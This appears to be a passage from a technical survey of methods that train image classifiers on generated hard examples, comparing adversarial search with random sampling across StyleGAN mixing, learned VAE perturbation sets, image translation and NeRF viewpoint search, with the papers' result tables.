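In *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019) tested whether searching for hard images beats sampling at random, with both methods drawing on the same search space, as a fair test requires. They used StyleGAN, a GAN that converts its random code into "styles" and feeds them in at successive resolutions. On faces, the coarse styles mainly control features such as pose, and the fine styles mainly control colour.

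Their method, AdvMix, splits the styles into a coarse part $z_\parallel$, which may affect the label, and a fine part $z_\perp$, which they assume does not. The search keeps the coarse part of a real image and looks for the worst fine part:

$$\tilde z_\perp^{*}=\arg\max_{\tilde z_\perp}\;L\big(f_w(G(z_\parallel,\tilde z_\perp)),\,y\big)$$

For each training photograph, AdvMix first runs a single optimisation of about 2,000 steps to find the styles from which StyleGAN reproduces it. During training, AdvMix takes the fine styles of a random generated image and adjusts them with seven gradient steps that raise the loss, keeping them within a small box around their original values. It does this from five random starts. The control method, RandMix, also takes random fine styles but uses no gradient steps, which makes it the open-loop counterpart to the closed-loop AdvMix.

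The first test used handwritten digits coloured red, green or blue. In training the colour went with the digit, while in the test it was random, so a classifier that had learned colours would fail. Gowal and colleagues then varied how often StyleGAN itself had seen each colour. Accuracy for a simple linear classifier was:

| Digits used to train StyleGAN | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| All three colours equally common | 88.55% | 85.07% |
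| 99% red | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | 53.56% | 85.00% |

When the generator produced all the colours equally often, random sampling was better by 3.5 points, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to the instability of adversarial training. When green and blue digits became very rare, random sampling hardly ever produced them, but the search still found them because the classifier got them wrong.

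Ignoring how common a setting is helps here, though it was a fault in the camera-trap example, because colours that were rare in the generator's output were common in the test. The gap was much smaller, at 98.79% against 97.63% in the most skewed case, when a convolutional network replaced the linear classifier and the range of colours was wider.

The second test used four attributes labelled in CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities' faces. One was smiling, and Gowal and colleagues withheld the names of the other three because they were sensitive. They measured ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy, which is accuracy on the worst images that an attack can find within an allowed set. The attack was a stronger version of the search used in training, with ten starts.

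| Attribute | Ordinary accuracy: normal training | RandMix | AdvMix | Robust accuracy: normal training | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.49% | 96.70% | 97.56% | 40.35% | 39.41% | 84.29% |
| 2 (smiling) | 90.22% | 90.36% | 92.29% | 18.60% | 23.51% | 74.55% |
| 3 | 83.52% | 84.49% | 85.65% | 3.31% | 3.19% | 69.55% |
| 4 | 78.05% | 76.41% | 79.47% | 0.23% | 0.42% | 47.95% |

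AdvMix had higher ordinary accuracy than RandMix on all four attributes, by 0.9 to 3.1 points. CelebA's test set has about 20,000 images, so sampling error is a few tenths of a point, although variation between training runs could add to it. This is better evidence for generating images from the model's own errors than the ten-class experiment, because the two methods use the same generator and search space, and the test set is forty times larger. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the fine styles of CelebA's training and test photographs differ slightly and that the search makes up for this, but they don't test that explanation.

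The much larger gains in robust accuracy are weaker evidence, since the attack resembles the training procedure. They also depend on the assumption that changing fine styles doesn't change the label, which is plausible for smiling but would be false for hair colour. In the images that AdvMix altered, brighter skin and rosy cheeks tended to make the classifier predict "smiling". Gowal and colleagues suspect it learned this association from flash photographs taken at parties.

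### Using coarse changes as well

In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) object that finding the styles of every training photograph takes too much computation for large datasets, and that restricting the search to fine styles is unnecessary. Their method starts from random StyleGAN images and changes the styles at any resolution, or the separate noise inputs that supply details too small to affect the composition.

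Each step moves towards the class to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability, and the search stops once the classifier misclassifies the image. Only images misclassified within ten steps are added to the training set, which excludes those that would need a large and probably unrealistic change. To vary the images, the search works on a few neighbouring layers at a time. The classifier then trains on equal numbers of clean and altered images.

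On ten scene categories from LSUN, a large photograph collection, ordinary accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.5%, and accuracy under the method's own attack rose from 0% to 78.4%. For classifying faces by gender, ordinary accuracy rose from 95.7% to 96.2%, and accuracy under attack from 0% to 83.6%. Searching a different GAN, which draws a scene from a map of its objects, raised pixel-labelling accuracy from 67.9% to 69.1%. The accuracy of a cat and car classifier trained on LSUN also rose on ImageNet photographs, from 91.4% to 92.0%.

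All these gains in ordinary accuracy are small, and Poursaeed and colleagues do not report how much they vary across repeated runs. They also compare against the original classifier, with no counterpart to RandMix, so some or all of the gain might have come from adding StyleGAN images of any kind.

The StyleGAN method stands out more on attacks it was not trained on. The LSUN classifier kept 39.4% accuracy against small pixel changes, 47.8% against small distortions of shape and 52.3% against recolouring. Adversarial training on pixel changes gave 56.7% against those changes but only 5.1% against distortions of shape, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 81.2%. Perceptual adversarial training, which limits how different an image looks rather than how much its pixels change, did about as well as the StyleGAN method on pixel changes and distortions but ten points worse on recolouring,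 and its accuracy on unaltered images was 72.4%.

Poursaeed and colleagues argue that changing an image's coarse styles does not change its label. They had three workers label each of 4,800 altered images of scenes, cars and cats, and the majority agreed with the intended label for 98.7% of images with altered styles and 99.7% of those with altered noise. This supports their claim for those categories, but it may not hold for a label like smiling, where coarse styles may affect the expression. The limits on the search also seem to matter. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained classifiers on images from an earlier GAN search by Song and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.1 to 1.4 points on three datasets.

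### Are on-manifold errors ordinary errors?

Given these mixed results, when should training on a GAN's hard images help? Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, base their answer on the data manifold, the thin, curved subset of all possible pixel patterns that real images occupy. They argue that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold. A trained classifier has a low loss almost everywhere on it, so the quickest way to raise the loss is to move straight off it. A search through latent codes stays on the manifold, at least to the extent that the generator reproduces it.

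They define an on-manifold adversarial example as an altered version $\tilde x$ of an image with label $y$ that satisfies

$$f(\tilde x)\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad p(y\mid\tilde x)>p(y'\mid\tilde x)\ \text{ for every } y'\neq y$$

where $f$ is the classifier and $p$ is the true distribution of images and labels. The classifier gets the image wrong, but $y$ is still the most probable label. Such an image could turn up in an ordinary test set, where it would simply count as a mistake. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, so training on them should improve ordinary accuracy.

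Their cleanest test of this used FONTS, a dataset they made from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, slanted, scaled and rotated. Because they wrote the program that generates the images, they knew the manifold exactly. They trained five classifiers at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed. Training with on-manifold examples reduced test error considerably, especially when there were few training images. Training with random changes to the latent code did not have this effect.

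With real data they had to learn the manifold, using a separate generator for each class that combined a VAE with a GAN's discriminator. The benefit was still significant on EMNIST handwritten characters, but it diminished on small pictures of clothing and on CelebA faces, where the generators were less accurate. When a single generator covered all the classes, the search could cross from one class into another, and training on the results made test accuracy slightly worse than normal training did. The benefit therefore depends on the search preserving each image's label.

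An on-manifold example can occur, but its probability may be tiny, and Stutz and colleagues say that their search finds hard images regardless of their likelihood. Training on the upside-down photographs in the camera-trap example would correct generalisation errors but hardly change the average loss. Differences in likelihood matter little on FONTS, because the transformations are evenly spread over their range and no rotation is rarer than another.

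Later experiments on more varied photographs gave a different result. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) trained a StyleGAN on ten broad ImageNet categories and replaced every training and test photograph with the closest image the StyleGAN could produce, so that all their images lay exactly on a known manifold. Normal training reached 74.7% accuracy on 7,200 test images. Training on latent-code attacks reached 78.1% with five gradient steps and 80.8% with one.

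The five-step classifier was more robust to latent-code attacks, with 27.5% accuracy compared with 20.2% for the other classifier, but training on the easier examples improved ordinary accuracy more. Both classifiers scored below 1% under pixel attacks. Training with both kinds of attack gave 78.0% ordinary accuracy and 37.9% accuracy under pixel attacks.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, found the opposite effect on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs. Training on latent-code attacks reduced ordinary accuracy from 91.8% to 78.9%, slightly worse than the 80.7% that resulted from training on pixel attacks. On MNIST digits the change was only from 98.8% to 98.6%. (The ImageNet figures in their paper match those of Lin and colleagues almost exactly, so they do not count as a separate test.)

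They also solve a simplified case in which the data are normally distributed. Training on latent-code attacks stretches the classifier's model of the data along the directions in which images vary most, while training on pixel attacks stretches it along the directions in which they vary least. This explains why neither kind of training protects against the other kind of attack.

The disagreement most likely comes from the test data. Lin and colleagues tested on images from the same generator that supplied the attacks, as Stutz and colleagues did with the known manifold of FONTS. The CIFAR-10 test images are real photographs, and an imperfect generator gives the classifier hard examples from a slightly different distribution. Stutz and colleagues likewise expect the benefit to depend on how closely the generator matches the real data. The claim is therefore least reliable for complex photographs,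 which generators reproduce least accurately.

Repeated rounds of training did not use up the hard MNIST images that a GAN could generate, which suggests that such images are not a limited stock of ordinary errors. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) adjusted the GAN's weights, instead of the latent code, until its digits fooled the classifier. Each round added 80,000 such digits to the training set and trained the classifier until it got almost all of them right. After 30 rounds, a newly adjusted GAN could still fool the classifier with most of its digits.

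Adjusting the generator's weights allows more freedom than searching a fixed latent space, so some of these digits may lie well off the manifold. In a related experiment with a different classifier, human judges agreed with the intended label for only 80% of the digits. Still, the result shows that a generator can keep finding new errors after the classifier has been trained on every error found so far.

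### Sampling without a search

Later work on GAN training data has focused more on refreshing images than on mining hard ones. Researchers who want varied synthetic images have largely turned to text-to-image diffusion models, but a GAN produces an image in one pass instead of many denoising steps, so it can generate images as fast as a classifier trains on them. Serez and colleagues, who cite Besnier and colleagues on the lack of diversity in generated data, use a method called continuous sampling. The GAN runs on the same graphics card as the network being trained and generates a new batch for every training step, so no image is repeated or needs to be stored.

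In a speed test on four graphics cards, continuous sampling was considerably faster than the standard loader for stored photographs and slightly slower than a specialised fast loader. It drew more power while running, but its total carbon emissions were comparable to the standard loader's. Serez and colleagues warn that the computation required could become very high for large images or large generators.

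They used it for contrastive learning, in which a network learns without labels to give similar descriptions to two versions of one image and different descriptions to unrelated images. They made the two versions by altering some of the GAN's codes, and tested the network by training a simple classifier on its descriptions. With a StyleGAN trained on cars, the network reached 47.0% on a benchmark of car models, against 33.4% for a network trained on real photographs. Training on GAN images did worse than training on real photographs on ImageNet (42.5% against 49.1%), but slightly better on average across seven other datasets (59.6% against 58.2%). They do not report how much of this is due to continuous sampling and how much to the way they alter the codes.

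Continuous sampling is open-loop, but in the same experiments Serez and colleagues also tested whether harder examples help. They altered the codes either at random or with changes learned by raising a network's contrastive loss, which makes the two versions harder to match. The random changes gave better results on ImageNet (42.5% against 39.5%), on the seven other datasets (59.6% against 54.9%) and on cars (47.0% against 35.2%). On ImageNet, the learned changes did better only with a different training method, which was used without continuous sampling (54.4% against 53.7%).

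## Perturbation sets learned by a variational autoencoder

A GAN search has no obvious place to stop, because nothing in the latent space marks where an image no longer matches its label. Wong and Kolter first limit which images the search may reach by defining a perturbation set $\mathcal S(x)$ for each photograph $x$. This set should contain all the versions of the photograph that keep its label. For a photograph of a giraffe at a waterhole, these might include the same giraffe in fog, at dusk or slightly out of focus.

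The fixed set of standard adversarial training, a small ball of pixel changes, leaves out fog, and a ball large enough to include it would also include a vast number of images that no camera would record. The learned set keeps the ball but moves it into latent space:

$$\mathcal S(x)=\{\,g(z,x)\;:\;\|z\|\le\epsilon\,\}$$

Here $g$ is a decoder that takes a photograph and a latent code $z$ and returns an altered version of the photograph. The code encodes a change, such as adding thick fog, rather than a whole image.

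### Training on pairs

The decoder learns from pairs of images $(x,\tilde x)$, where $\tilde x$ is an altered version of $x$. It belongs to a conditional VAE, a VAE whose networks receive an extra input, in this case the original photograph. An encoder sees both images and returns a cloud of likely codes for the change between them. A prior network sees only the original and returns a cloud of codes for the changes it might undergo. The decoder takes the original and a code and tries to reproduce the altered image. Training pushes up

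$$\mathbb E_{q(z|\tilde x,x)}[\log p(\tilde x|z,x)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|\tilde x,x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)$$

This is the ordinary VAE objective with the original photograph as an extra input. The prior network's distribution replaces the usual fixed prior, so the codes for real changes end up where that distribution has high probability. Since the decoder already has the original photograph, it only needs to learn the change, and Wong and Kolter report that its images avoid the blurriness typical of VAEs.

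The prior network also sets the scale of the ball. If it gives photograph $x$ a cloud of codes with centre $\mu(x)$ and spread $\sigma(x)$, the search uses codes $z=\mu(x)+\sigma(x)\,u$ with $\|u\|\le\epsilon$. The radius $\epsilon$ is therefore in units of the spread predicted for that photograph.

To choose the radius $\epsilon$, Wong and Kolter measure how far the encoder's centre for each held-out pair lies from the prior's centre, and use the largest distance. For one set of corrupted photographs this gave a radius of 28, although three quarters of the real corruptions lay within 10.2. They prefer a set that is too large to one that leaves out real changes.

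The search for the worst code uses projected gradient ascent, as in standard adversarial training, but applies it to $u$ instead of the pixels. It starts at the centre of the ball and takes fixed-length steps up the gradient of the loss. If a step leaves the ball, the search shrinks $u$ to length $\epsilon$ without changing its direction.

The search may not need to go far. Locus Lab (2020), the research group behind the method, published an example with a single photograph of a frog and a ball of radius 11. The search took seven steps of length 0.2, so it moved at most 1.4 from the centre, and it found a blurred frog that the classifier labelled "cat".

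### What the two theorems prove

A learned perturbation set might omit real changes or contain absurd ones. Wong and Kolter propose two criteria for judging it. The necessary subset property requires the set to contain an image within some error $\delta$ of each real altered image. Sufficient likelihood requires real changes to have a high probability under random sampling from the set.

Two theorems connect these criteria to the training objective. Both assume that training has succeeded to a stated degree. Let $e$ be a bound on the average squared error of the decoder's reproductions when codes come from the encoder, and let $K_i$ be a bound on twice the KL divergence (the penalty in the objective) for the $i$-th number in the code. Let $r$ be the radius that contains a share $1-\alpha$ of a standard bell curve in as many dimensions as the code has. Theorem 1 states that some code in the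 ball reproduces the altered image with squared error at most $\delta$, where

$$\epsilon=Br+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i},\qquad \delta=\frac{e}{1-\alpha}$$

and $B$ is a constant that depends on the $K_i$ and is never below 1. The proof has two steps. If the average error over the encoder's cloud is at most $e$, the error can't exceed $e/(1-\alpha)$ everywhere in the central part of the cloud, so at least one good code lies there. The KL terms then limit how far the encoder's cloud can be shifted or stretched relative to the prior's, which gives the distance of that code from the prior's centre.

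Theorem 2 bounds the average squared error of random codes within radius $r$ by $eH/(1-\alpha)$. The factor $H$ grows exponentially with the $K_i$ and $r$, so this bound is much weaker. With perfect training, $e$, the $K_i$ and both error bounds would go to zero, but Wong and Kolter note that real VAEs may be unable to reach that limit.

On the corrupted photographs, the KL divergence averaged 69.3, so $\sqrt{\sum_i K_i}$ is about 11.8 for a typical pair. The code has about 500 numbers, and a ball containing half of a bell curve in 500 dimensions has a radius of about 22. Theorem 1 therefore needs a radius of at least 34, but the paper's set has a radius of 28. A smaller $r$ could reduce the required radius to 28, but the ball would then contain so little of the bell curve that $\delta$ would be useless. The theorems give a reason to choose this kind of model, but whether a particular set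 is any good has to be measured.

On test photographs, the closest image in the set had a mean squared error of 0.005, or a typical error of about 7% of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random draws had a mean squared error of 0.029, and the most distant image a search could find had one of 0.17.

Neither theorem limits that last figure. Wong and Kolter illustrate the gap with a function that is zero except for a spike, which can be made so tall and narrow that the function's average is almost zero while its peak is enormous. A decoder could similarly produce good images for nearly every code but a terrible one in a tiny region that random draws almost never hit. Gradient ascent on the classifier's loss might well lead to such a region. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space (2023)* shows that VAEs have this weakness by searching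 for small changes to a code that ruin the decoder's output.

A large maximum error isn't always a fault, though. A set of rotated digits should contain images far from any one rotated digit, so the maximum error can't distinguish valid variation from broken images.

### Corrupted photographs

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 with 12 artificial corruptions, including fog, snow, motion blur and JPEG compression, all at the highest severity. This produced 600,000 corrupted training images. Three other corruptions (Gaussian blur, spatter and saturated colour) were held out for testing.

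The comparison separates the generator's contribution from the feedback's. One classifier was trained directly on the corrupted photographs, a second on random draws from the learned set, and a third on the worst images the search found in that set. The table also includes a classifier trained on clean photographs and one trained on pixel attacks. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and the last three columns give robust accuracy against a 50-step search within each radius.

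| Training images | Clean test | 12 known corruptions | 3 unseen corruptions | Radius 2.7 | Radius 3.9 | Radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 20.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Pixel attacks | 90.8 | 74.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 48.1 | 20.6 |
| Corrupted photographs | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random draws from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
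| Worst images in the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 72.1 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Training on random draws from the learned set gave higher accuracy than training on the corrupted photographs, by 3.9 points on clean images, 2.8 on known corruptions and 4.6 on unseen ones. This is likely because the decoder can produce mixtures and intermediate strengths that the 12 fixed corruptions lack. Adding the search changed these three accuracies by +0.1, −0.2 and +0.3 points. Sampling error on 10,000 clean test images is about 0.2 points, and Wong and Kolter report only one figure per method, so there is no sign that the search affected ordinary accuracy.

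The result differs for robust accuracy, which at radius 10.2 rose from 17.8% to 43.4% with random draws and to 55.6% with the search. The search accounted for about a third of the total improvement, and random, open-loop sampling from a better generator accounted for the rest.

The three radii are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the real corruptions' distances from the centre. A ball of radius 5 contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out snow, frost, fog and glass blur. The advantage of the search is therefore only about 3 points when the set contains mostly blur and compression, and much larger once it includes weather.

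The search raised ordinary accuracy in the face experiment of Gowal and colleagues, but not with the conditional VAE. Their experiment with coloured digits suggests why, since searching helped only when the generator rarely produced the colours in the test. The conditional VAE learned from the same corruptions that the test contains, so random draws should already cover them well. If that is right, feedback from the model's errors should help less when the generator has the sufficient likelihood property.

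Wong and Kolter also tried randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the latent code many times and takes the classifier's most common answer. Training with this noise, again without any search, gave the highest accuracy on known corruptions (92.6%) but only 83.9% on unseen ones. Smoothing can also certify an answer by proving, with a 0.1% chance of error, that no code within a given radius would change it. It certified at most 39.4% of test images as correct at radius 3.9 and none at radius 10.2.

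### Changes in lighting

The second experiment used real lighting changes, from a dataset of about a thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The task is to label every pixel with its material, such as wood or fabric. No lighting condition is the "clean" one, so the VAE trained on random pairs of photographs of the same scene. The learned perturbation set has a radius of 17, which covers all the held-out pairs.

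| Training images | Ordinary lighting changes | Radius 7.35 | Radius 8.81 | Radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed light | 37.2% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 14.9% |
| Photographs under all lights | 45.2% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 27.1% |
| Random draws from the learned set | 41.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 24.7% |
| Worst images in the learned set | 41.7% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.4% |

Compared with training directly on the photographs, adversarial training raised worst-case accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4% but lowered accuracy on ordinary lighting changes from 45.2% to 41.7%. The learned set caused that loss, not the adversarial search, since training on random draws from the set had already reduced ordinary accuracy to 41.5%. The photographs included 25 real lights for every scene, so the generator may have added little beyond its own errors. Compared with random draws, the search raised worst-case accuracy by 10.7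 points at the full radius. It raised ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is negligible on a test of 30 scenes.

A robot that works in normal rooms would do better with the plain photographs. The search might be worthwhile for one that must not fail under any plausible light, provided that the worst images are plausible. At radius 17, the search had begun to produce dark shadows that hide parts of the scene. A plank in total darkness is still wood, but nobody could tell that from the image, so it is doubtful that labels are preserved at the edge of this set.

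### Learning a change without pairs

Paired images are hard to collect outdoors. A camera trap can photograph an empty waterhole in clear air and again in fog, but it will not catch the same giraffe in the same pose both times. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, avoid this problem by learning from two unmatched collections, such as street signs in sunshine and different street signs in snow. They use MUNIT, an image translation system that combines autoencoders with GANs. It splits an image into its content and a "nuisance" code of two to eight numbers that describes conditions such as the weather. Changing the code while keeping the content produces many snowy versions of one sunny sign.

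Wong and Kolter think pairs are worth the trouble because they specify exactly which change the model should learn. The necessary subset error also can't be measured without pairs, because there is no true altered image to compare with. Robey and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees a faithful model. They saved one translator at eight points in its training and trained classifiers with each copy. The earliest copy produced noise and gave no benefit, but the classifiers improved as the translator did.

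Their three training methods use increasing amounts of feedback. The first draws nuisance codes at random and trains on all the results. The second draws several times and trains on the draw with the highest loss. The third uses gradient ascent on the code, as Wong and Kolter do. In one experiment the classifiers trained on labelled images from one condition and took the test in another, for which the translator had seen only unlabelled images:

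| Change between training and test | No generated images | Random draws | Hardest of several draws | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, brighter | 30.5% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| House numbers, more contrast | 55.9% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.2% |
| German traffic signs, brighter | 40.3% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| German traffic signs, more contrast | 44.5% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |
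| Traffic signs, snow | 52.0% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Traffic signs, haze | 57.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| Traffic signs, rain | 62.6% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

Averaged over the seven rows, accuracy is 49.0% without generated images, 68.5% with random draws, 69.4% with the hardest of several draws and 64.2% with the gradient search. Most of the improvement again comes from having the generator. Compared with random draws, a little feedback (the hardest of several draws) added about one point, and the strongest feedback (the gradient search) lowered the average by about four, although it was far ahead on brighter German signs.

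Robey and colleagues conclude that sampling generally works better than adversarial search, but they count the second method as sampling even though it is closed-loop: it uses the classifier's loss to choose among draws. The feedback is weak because the method compares total losses over a batch, which vary much less than the losses on single images.

They also varied the amount of search on the brighter house numbers. Increasing the number of draws from one to 20 raised the second method's accuracy from 81.2% to 83.2%, but increasing the number of gradient steps from one to ten lowered the third method's accuracy from 81.9% to 75.7%. With a single draw, the first two methods are the same procedure, yet they scored 81.7% and 81.2%, so differences of half a point are not meaningful here. All these accuracies are well above those for the same change in the table, so only comparisons within each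 experiment are reliable. Robey and colleagues suggest that more gradient steps find more challenging images, which would mean that harder examples were less useful in this case.

The learned changes also transferred to other datasets and classes. A translator that had learned brightness changes from German signs raised accuracy on a different sign dataset from 47.6% to 72.4% with random draws, 73.0% with the hardest draw and 67.8% with the gradient search. On ImageNet, with random draws alone, a translator that had learned from ten classes raised a classifier's accuracy on 50 other classes from 26.9% to 53.0% for brightened photographs and from 20.9% to 31.1% for snowy ones.

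*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness (2025)* describes an adversarial perturbation model that takes an image and its label and returns a distribution of changes rather than the single worst change. The method trains this network in the style of a GAN, then trains the main model on samples from it.

### Testing inside the training set

In Wong and Kolter's experiments, feedback most clearly improves robust accuracy. As in the face experiment, the attack used to measure it resembles the training, because both search the same ball through the same decoder. Wong and Kolter expect training against one set of changes to give the best results on that set. Such robustness can fail to extend to other kinds of attack. In an MNIST experiment by Xiao and colleagues, training on latent-code attacks gave 96.8% accuracy against those attacks and 2.1% against pixel attacks, slightly below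 the 3.9% from ordinary training.

The necessary subset property offers a partial answer. Locus Lab argues that if the learned set contains the real changes, the highest loss within the set is at least as high as the loss on any of them, so robustness within the set carries over to real changes. This would be strictly true if the set contained the real images exactly, but it contains approximations, and classifiers can change their answers over very small pixel differences. The argument also does not show that the search was necessary, because a classifier may fail on images that only the decoder could produce and still handle every real one.

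A test without the generator would help to settle this. A photograph could count as correct only if the classifier gets all 12 of its real corrupted versions right, which would measure the worst case over real changes. Wong and Kolter's tables give only the average over corruptions, and the search made no difference to that average.

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets (2021)* is a theoretical study of a learner that doesn't know the perturbation set and can only interact with an attacker. It bounds the number of successful attacks needed before the learner becomes robust. The bounds depend on how complex the permitted classifiers are and require no assumptions about that set.

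Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, also use a learned set, but instead of attacking the classifier they try to prove that no code in the ball leads to a wrong answer. To do this, they join the decoder and the classifier into one network. Unlike randomised smoothing, a completed proof leaves no chance of error, but the method handles only small networks. They tested it on MNIST digits that a learned model had slanted. At radius 0.1, they certified 86.6% of the tested images for a classifier trained on random draws from the model, 73.8% for one trained on pixel attacks and 62.4% for one with ordinary training. The test included no classifier trained with a latent search, so it doesn't show whether feedback would produce more provable robustness than random draws.

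The value of a proof about a learned set still depends on the quality of the set, and Wu and colleagues warn that the assumptions behind Wong and Kolter's theorems may fail in practice. They recommend checking both the learned changes and the counterexamples that failed proofs produce. A realistic counterexample means the classifier needs more training, but if shadow hides the scene, the problem is in the generator, and training the classifier on that image would be a mistake.

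## Searching camera viewpoints with neural radiance fields

A search through the VAE's perturbation set could produce shadows that hid parts of the scene. A neural radiance field avoids much of this problem because its settings are easy to interpret. The search moves a camera around an object without changing the object.

### From a pose to a picture

To colour one pixel, a NeRF's renderer samples $N$ points along a ray from the camera and computes

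$$\hat C=\sum_{i=1}^{N} T_i\,\big(1-e^{-\tau_i\delta_i}\big)\,c_i,\qquad T_i=e^{-\sum_{j<i}\tau_j\delta_j}$$

The network supplies the colour $c_i$ and density $\tau_i$ of each point, $\delta_i$ is the distance to the next point, and $T_i$ is the share of light that gets past everything in front. Suppose $\tau\delta$ is 0.1 at a nearly empty point and 5 at the solid surface behind it. The first point contributes 9.5% of the pixel's colour, the surface 89.9%, and everything further back the remaining 0.6%.

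Changing the camera's pose changes the rays but not the network. A pose has six parameters, three angles and three position coordinates, and Dong and colleagues limited the range of all six. In their ViewFool experiments, one angle could cover a full circle, the other two could cover 60 and 140 degrees, and the camera could move only a short distance along each axis.

The limits are meant to keep the object recognisable. Changing the pose cannot turn a keyboard into a computer mouse, because the NeRF contains only the keyboard, but it can hide the keyboard's identifying features, for example by showing it edge-on as a thin bar. Labels are therefore much more reliable than in a search of a GAN's latent space, though not entirely reliable. Dong and colleagues write that people can easily recognise the images their search found, but they support this by printing the images rather than with a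 labelling test.

Because the search varies only the camera viewpoint, it also cannot find errors caused by fog or a cluttered desk. The method requires objects that hold their shape, so the 100 objects in the ViewFool experiments include no animals, and the method would be of little use for the camera trap.

### Learning a distribution of bad viewpoints

ViewFool looks for a distribution $p(v)$ over poses, using

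$$\max_{p(v)}\;\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)),y)\big]+\lambda\,H(p)$$

where $R(v)$ is the image from pose $v$, $f$ is the classifier, $H$ is the entropy and $\lambda$ sets how much entropy counts. The entropy term keeps the search from settling on a single pose, and Dong and colleagues also have practical reasons for wanting a spread. Nobody can hold a real camera at an exact pose, and a NeRF is an imperfect copy of its object. If a classifier fails across a whole range of views, a rendering flaw is unlikely to be the cause.

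The distribution starts as a bell curve with a centre $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ for each of the six numbers. An S-shaped function (tanh) then squeezes every draw into the allowed range. One run goes as follows:

1. Draw 50 poses, render them and record the classifier's loss on each image.
2. Move each centre by the average of $L\,\sigma\epsilon-2\lambda\tanh(\mu+\sigma\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the random noise behind each draw. The first part favours draws with a high loss. The second pulls the centre back towards the middle of the range, where the distribution has more room to spread.
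3. Adjust the spreads by a similar rule.
4. Repeat 100 times.

This is a natural evolution strategy. Backpropagating through the renderer instead would require tracking about 20 million points for one 400-by-400-pixel image, which takes more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. The evolution strategy avoids this but needs 5,000 renderings per object. On one graphics card, the search took about 4.5 hours per object, after 6.5 hours to train the NeRF.

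Dong and colleagues tested the search on 3D computer models of 100 objects, against two ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. The table shows the percentage of images each classifier got wrong. The last column uses the pose at the centre of the learned distribution but renders it from the original 3D model instead of the NeRF.

| Classifier | Choice of poses | Poses drawn from the distribution | Central pose, NeRF | Central pose, original model |
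|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random | 54.0% | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | Search without entropy | 92.0% | 96% | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | Search with entropy | 88.8% | 98% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16 | Random | 47.5% | – | – |
| ViT-B/16 | Search without entropy | 85.0% | 91% | 77% |
| ViT-B/16 | Search with entropy | 82.1% | 92% | 88% |

ResNet-50 misclassifies objects in random poses more than half the time, although it gets 80.7% of the NeRFs' own training images right. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the wide range of angles, and the search raises the failure rate by another 35 points or so. The entropy term widened the spread of the first angle from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees. It lowered the success rate on drawn poses by about three points, but more of the central poses still worked on the original model. The gain was only four objects out of 100 for ResNet-50, in a single run, but eleven for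 ViT-B/16.

Viewpoints found by searching for ResNet-50's errors also fooled other classifiers, from 59.6% of the time for Swin-B, a newer transformer, to 90.4% for Mixer-B. So the search mostly finds views that are hard for image classifiers in general, not just for ResNet-50.

In the paper's most convincing test, Dong and colleagues photographed eight real objects with a phone, 100 pictures each, and trained a NeRF on each set. They ran the search against ResNet-50, then filmed each object from around the pose the search had found. ResNet-50 misclassified all 100 frames for a school bus and a warplane (presumably toys), a keyboard and a shoe. It misclassified 99% of frames for a French loaf, 95% for a pineapple and 81% for a second warplane. It never failed on an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

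These errors therefore occur in photographs as well as renderings. The test doesn't show how often people photograph keyboards from such positions, and it includes no frames from random positions for comparison.

Dong and colleagues also turned the viewpoints into a benchmark, ImageNet-V, with 10,000 renderings of the 100 objects on white backgrounds. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views of these objects, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. Classifiers trained against pixel attacks also did poorly, which fits the earlier evidence that robustness to one set of changes often doesn't extend to another.

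### Training on the viewpoints

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* introduces VIAT (viewpoint-invariant adversarial training), which adds the training step that ViewFool lacks. VIAT needed many more objects, so the paper also introduces IM3D, a set of 1,000 3D models in 100 ImageNet classes, with one object in ten kept for testing.

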